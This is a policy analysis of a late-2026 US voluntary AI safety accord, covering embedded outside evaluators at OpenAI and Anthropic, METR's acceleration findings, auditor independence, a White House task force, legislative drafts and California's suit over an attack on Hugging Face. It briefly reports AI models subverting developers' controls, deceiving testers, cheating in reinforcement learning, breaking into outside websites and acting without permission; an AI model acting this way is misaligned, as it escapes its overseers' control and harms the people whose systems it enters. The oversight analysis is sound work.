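OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It divided the work among the evaluators Apollo, METR and Transluce and the company Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they run.

| Arrangement | Scope | What the company can redact | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with ongoing access to internal tools | Certain sensitive findings | METR, with no veto for Anthropic |
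| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice; six people for four months | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Apollo, in two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Confidential information | METR, though OpenAI can request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work; six weeks | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce, but with no results on internal-only models |
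| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Confidential information | Goodfire, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success. It can also reward a model for cheating, if the cheating goes unnoticed.)

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff get access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce says none of this is comparable to "employee-like" access.

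The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most troubling term. The summer's break-ins began in internal tests, and if Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers, it could not tell the public. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. The accord's upper layers should work together this way, but the finding would go no further than a few directors.

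Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager switched off a monitor to meet a deadline, and the logs are unclear. OpenAI can decline to confirm it, and readers will learn only that OpenAI declined. The rule does protect OpenAI from gossip. Apollo also secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

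Mowshowitz was pleased and dissatisfied at once. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called the assessors "four good picks" and thought people should be happy that OpenAI had done this when nobody was forcing it to. He considered the subversion of safeguards, which Apollo is to examine, "a central thing to worry about". Goodfire's part looked to him a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomed the extra help. (He also mentions a report that Goodfire had turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence.)

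His main complaint was that the programme does not give evaluators the employee-level access Altman had promised on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also called the pilot much more restrictive than that promise. OpenAI presented the programme as keeping its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz found "plausibly true", but did not mention Altman's pledge.

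If he is right on both counts, the accord commits its signatories to less than one of them had offered seventeen days earlier. It may also have made it easier for OpenAI to back away from that offer, because the company could point to a newer, weaker promise that it was keeping. Mowshowitz hoped the pilot would lead to the original commitment, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. But on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not reach a definite answer.

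Using four assessors rather than relying mainly on METR prevents a single friendly or mistaken evaluator from deciding the verdict. But each assessor sees only part of OpenAI, so a problem that falls between their assignments may be nobody's responsibility.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best example so far of what an outsider can learn. It covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The accord's question is slightly different, namely whether controls work, but the speedup affects how long anyone has to fix any that don't.

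METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting about two months before the company announced the six-person arrangement. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

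They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test results into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

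Access to unreleased models affected this result. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that capability had jumped once and the pace had otherwise not changed. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

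Mowshowitz observed that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. So the public can check roughly how fast Anthropic has been going, but has to take METR's word that nothing obvious is about to slow it down. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

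Anthropic's reason for the redactions is good, especially for anyone who wants the race to slow down, but it only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report. He suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

METR's most useful discovery may be in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026). METR had read the private version of a report Anthropic published in August. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the speedup was plausibly above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

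The public sentence wasn't false, but it left readers more confident than its writers were, and no test of a model would have revealed that. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for accelerating research. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR's review may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic did not accept METR's reasoning.

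An auditor can also get a company to correct its own account. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR explained that for an earlier Anthropic report, from February, it saw five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the published text.

### Whom the White House would trust

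Outside audits also depend on the government and the companies accepting the auditors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September, before the signing, some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious threat.

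Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Others told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models.

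The two charges imply opposite biases, since a believer in AI catastrophe would presumably exaggerate the danger and a friend of the companies would play it down. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR called the risk of catastrophe low but also concluded that the company had understated its own acceleration, which doesn't fit either bias very well. That is a short record, though, and an evaluator's staff can have both biases on different questions.

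Gyges makes the charge about the companies more carefully. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to step aside. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic if the same rules applied. Strict rules would disqualify many of the few people who can do the work, so disclosing conflicts and requiring waiting periods between jobs is probably a more sensible remedy. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover both disclosure and waiting periods.

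The alternatives also have problems. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. The contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI for clients, and its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations take a "performance-only view" and neglect, for example, how often a model creates security flaws in software. A large contractor would have more staff and fewer friendships with researchers, but it may also want to sell other services to AI companies.

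The administration did not settle the argument. An official told Curi that the companies had to reach a consensus on what they wanted and "haven't agreed on anything". The accord then left each company to find its own auditor, so the White House did not have to endorse METR or anyone else. Under this arrangement, an official who dislikes a finding can still dismiss the auditor as an effective altruist.

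### Companies auditing each other

Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models. The idea has merit because rivals have the expertise and computing power to do this, and a strong motive to find each other's faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited version in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results.

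Curi reports that some people consider the proposal unlikely because the competition is so fierce. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence specifically to keep it from other developers, and reviewers from a rival would need to see much of that evidence to do METR's job. They would also have reason to write a dishonestly harsh report, which could delay a competitor's launch, or a dishonestly mild one, which might earn a mild report in return.

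American nuclear operators have reviewed each other's plants since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But they mostly don't compete to build a better reactor first, and a federal regulator can shut a plant down. AI companies do race to build better models, and no regulator has that power over them. The companies can already test a rival's released model by buying access to it, so Musk's proposal would add little unless they opened up the unreleased systems they most want to hide from one another.

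## What companies and government have done since the signing

When the six companies signed the accord, it had no overseer and no deadlines for its steps. By the first week of December it had both, but it still had no penalties, and Congress had not turned any of it into law. The government did force an AI company to withdraw models in June 2026, before the accord existed.

### The Super Intelligence Force

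On 4 October Trump announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who runs the government's personnel office. Semafor's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks as members.

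Trump had told reporters that he would name someone to oversee the accord, and Clayton comes closest to filling that role. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the task force's working group on the accord, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Clayton's earlier government job was more relevant to this work than his current one. In Trump's first term he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the system of company audits that the four layers resemble. As director of national intelligence, he coordinates the spy agencies and cannot fine an AI company or take a model off the market.

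Trump did not say what powers the task force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day. Of its leaders, Ferguson probably has the most useful powers of his own, because the FTC can treat a false claim about an auditor as deception. His seat on the task force means he will hear early if a company is not doing what it promised, but he would then have to accuse the company of breaking an agreement he helps run.

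The task force also has two aims that can conflict. Trump put leadership first, writing that it would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and would protect the interests of all Americans. An official who found that the leading American model had poor controls would have to choose between those aims.

The task force adopted a charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day clock, so the task force has until 12 February 2027 to finish a report on the risks and opportunities of AI that also determines what the federal government is responsible for. It asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control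 and accountability". The last is fairly close to what safety writers mean by loss of control, a subject that the accord approaches only through its clause on hacking.

Clayton said on television that the meeting built on the accord. According to a White House account that Bloomberg obtained, the participants did not discuss any new laws or rules. One meeting is weak evidence that the administration means the accord to replace a law, and the February report is still the most obvious place to recommend codifying the four layers. If the report defines the government's responsibility without mentioning legislation, that will be much stronger evidence.

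### The demand to report rogue behaviour

The task force was asking companies for more than the accord does even before it had a charter. After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications, the task force told companies to report any "rogue behavior" by their products and fix it immediately, according to Semafor's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026), which called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

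Under the accord alone, a company could have argued that the model in the visa case had not hacked anything, because a model that fills in an application form uses the website much as any visitor would. "Rogue behaviour" clearly covers the case. The demand also changes who hears about a failure. Under the accord, the company's board hears about it, while Michael is now building a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

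This addresses much of the critics' complaint about reporting. But the reports will go to a senior defence official, and nobody has promised to publish them, so the public may learn no more than before. The system also depends on companies noticing their own incidents, which OpenAI failed to do when its agents got into two federal agencies' websites.

The warning named no penalty, so how seriously a company takes it depends on what the company thinks the government might do. The events of June are a better guide to that than anything in the accord.

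### Dates for the four layers

On 3 December the task force met the six companies to discuss putting the accord into practice. That evening the White House published a statement on its Rapid Response account on X, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported. The statement set these deadlines:

| Due | What each company is to do | What remains open |
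|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor examines, and by when |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls have to work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How high the minimum is |
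| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying | What follows if the committee does not meet |

The dates are the largest improvement to the accord so far. From New Year's Day, anyone can ask Meta or SpaceX who its auditor is, and a company without an answer has missed a date it agreed to. The dates also make auditors less likely to arrive too late to matter. They raise *p*, the increase in the chance of full compliance, at least for the steps that are easy to check.

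The deadlines are no more enforceable than the promises were. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that describes "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord". The wording is softest for the board committee, which matters most because it is the only layer with authority over a chief executive. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to having internal standards but will only "aim" to have the committee meet.

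The standards and the first board review are also due on the same day, so a committee that meets in mid-January may have no finished standards to review. An auditor who starts on 31 December will have a month to prepare for the meeting, whereas METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a single question. In the first reviews, directors will therefore rely mostly on what managers tell them. That is tolerable for a first review, but the published deadlines do not include a second one.

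The word "hire" could also cause trouble. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies they assess, so strictly speaking nobody can hire them, while any signatory can hire a consulting firm. The White House is unlikely to reject METR for that reason, and OpenAI has already presented both its paid and unpaid assessors as part of keeping the accord. Still, nothing in the statement stops a company from choosing an undemanding auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have the least to do to meet the auditing deadline, since both had let evaluators in by November. Nvidia and SpaceX have more to do. Neither Nvidia nor xAI, SpaceX's AI business, took part in METR's examination of internal models early in the year.

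Under the new statement's clause on hacking, companies' controls are to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways", whereas Mascellino's summary of the accord uses "unintended". The difference may be an accident of drafting, but it could matter to an auditor. If a company knows that its test environments sometimes leak onto the internet, another leak would be unintended but hardly unexpected.

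Officials and companies also used the statement to repeat the government's assessment that recent discoveries about cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment may well be right, but the statement shows that the government and the companies use the task force to agree on what to tell the public about a danger. That role is in tension with judging whether those companies have kept their promises.

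Safety writers had little chance to respond in print that week, because Mowshowitz's weekly issue came out on the day of the meeting and the Center for AI Safety's next newsletter was not due until 8 December. Stan, a reporter, objected that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Mowshowitz and the Center would probably share that objection.

### Congress on the day of the signing

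A bill that would reportedly have made safety reviews mandatory failed in the Senate on 29 September, while Trump was hosting the executives. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, for the bill, called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November.

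The timing only weakly supports the idea that the accord killed the bill. Unanimous consent seldom works for a contested bill, so Warner may have expected an objection and wanted to get it on record. The more serious effort, negotiations between the parties on a joint bill, was already in trouble. Early that morning, hours before the lunch at the White House, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled and that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the election.

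The accord may still have made it easier not to move the talks forward. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation. This suggests that *d*, the amount by which the accord lowers the chance of a binding law, is small, because promises signed by six companies do little to lower the chance of a law that was already likely to fail.

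The Senate negotiators had been seeking much more than the four layers. In mid-September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and the government a power to block unsafe models. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a company that neglects it can be liable for the damage. The accord includes neither measure, so writing its steps into law would not add them. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI, which is a serious drawback if the federal power turns out to be weak.

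### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's proposals

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

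The word "imminent" is a serious problem. Suppose tests suggest that a model could guide a competent amateur through making a dangerous virus. Disaster then depends on whether such a person turns up, which could happen next week or never. The risk might be unacceptable for years without being imminent on any particular day, and a judge who read the wording strictly would have to let the company go ahead.

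The requirement to go to court is easier to defend. A government that can block a model without going to court can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and Anthropic had reason to worry about this after June. There is a similar argument against licensing evaluators. Some White House officials considered METR too close to the AI companies, and a licensing requirement would have let them exclude it. But without a licence or some other test of competence and independence, the law would repeat the accord's weakness of letting each company choose its own auditor, and give it the authority of a statute.

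By early December, Amodei was asking for more, proposing a speed limit on self-improving AI in his second essay on slowing down. Unlike the blocking power in the leaked draft, the limit is one a company would have to obey without anyone first proving to a judge that catastrophe was close.

Amodei may have become more worried, since Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Endorsing a principle in an essay is also easier than putting it into a bill that Congress might pass. The rewritten draft will be a better guide to what Anthropic wants than the essay or the accord. If the draft contains a speed limit with penalties, Anthropic will have asked for a law that restrains its own most valuable research.

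None of this is strong evidence that the accord moved companies towards legislation. Amodei had taken his suggestions for a bill to the Senate majority leader the day before he signed. The accord might still help indirectly. Once Google and Meta have paid for an auditor and set up a board committee, a law requiring Microsoft and Amazon to do the same would cost Google and Meta almost nothing and would burden two competitors. Companies often come to favour regulation for such reasons.

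The same self-interest limits how much regulation the signatories will support. A signatory that already meets the four layers would gain from a law requiring them, but lose from one that also required it to halt training when a control fails. So the law most likely to grow out of the accord would add little to it. That would please people who want outside auditing, but those who want a slower race would have used up a rare chance to legislate.

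### The compulsion of June

Trump's 2 June order on the voluntary review of new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argued that all this amounted to a licensing system in practice.

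Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, in some cases even when they are in the United States. A company that serves a model over the internet has customers in many countries and usually employs people from several. It can't easily block all foreigners from using a model while still selling it to everyone else, which is probably why a rule about exports could make Anthropic withdraw the models.

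The government stopped two models within days, without a new law and without waiting for a court to find that anyone had done harm. The accord contains no compulsion of this kind. Trump and his officials object to standing rules, but they have been willing to use force on AI companies case by case.

Safety writers could take some comfort from that, because a government that can act in days might stop a model that was about to cause a catastrophe. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, and many of the dangers that worry the safety community do not depend on who the customer is. A model that escapes its developer's control during training, for example, has not been exported. Courts also have only limited power to review export decisions, so a company with a good answer to the government's concerns may have no place to present it.

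What happened in June also affects how voluntary the accord is in practice. Less than four months before the signing, all six signatories had seen the Commerce Department take their own or a rival's best models off the market. A company in that position has a reason to sign what the president puts in front of it, and to have an auditor by New Year's Eve, even if no law requires either. This makes compliance more likely than the text alone would suggest, but it also makes compliance depend on fear of one administration. A company with good friends in the White House, or a new president with other interests, could undo it quickly.

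### A review on unpublished terms

The pre-release review might have supplied the rules that export controls lack, but its terms remain secret. On 4 August Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatens national security (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Democrats were still pressing for answers two months later (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

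The order is public, and parts of it are quite specific. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the order's tasks for federal agencies with due dates, including 2 July for giving priority to the cybersecurity of military and other national security systems. Companies and outsiders most need to know what the reviewers look for in a model and what they do when they find it, but that part is missing.

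Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If officials published their tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, developers could train models to pass them, and a terrorist could learn which questions are worth asking. But officials could explain who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can contest it without helping terrorists. Without that explanation, outsiders can't check whether the government treats Anthropic and xAI alike, or whether reviewers look for loss of control as well as help with cyberattacks and weapons.

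The accord is public, but no official has to act on it. The officials who run the review have shown that they can stop a release, though outsiders can't tell what would lead them to do so. Nothing announced on 3 December connects the accord to the review. A modest law could, for example by requiring that the reviewers receive the auditors' findings and that the grounds for blocking a model be published.

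### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI announced its programme of embedded assessors the same day.

A lawsuit comes too late to prevent the harm it concerns, but it can force information out of a company in a way the accord can't. The state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. A court might therefore establish what happened to the internal warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed, long before any auditor reports on them.

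The accord could matter in later cases of this kind. OpenAI has now signed a statement that developers should keep their models from getting into other people's systems, so it would struggle to argue that expecting such controls is unreasonable. The accord helps California less in the present case, because the attack came in July, two months before the signing, and the question is what OpenAI should have foreseen then.

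Lawsuits could also make auditing worse. If an auditor describes a weakness in March and an agent exploits it in June, the March report becomes the best evidence against the company. This gives the company a strong reason to fix the weakness quickly, but also a reason to choose an auditor who puts as little as possible in writing. A law could reduce the incentive to avoid written findings by treating companies more leniently if they promptly report and fix a problem, but a voluntary accord cannot require courts to do so.

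A federal law might end some state action. Both the Senate draft of September and Anthropic's draft of October would have overridden state laws to some extent. Whether a suit like California's survived would depend on the wording. A clause aimed at state laws about AI might still allow claims under general law, while a broader one could block those too. If Congress made the four layers compulsory with small fines and took away the states' power to sue, the companies could face less compulsion than they do now. Someone who wants AI companies to pay for their accidents could reasonably prefer the voluntary accord to such a law.
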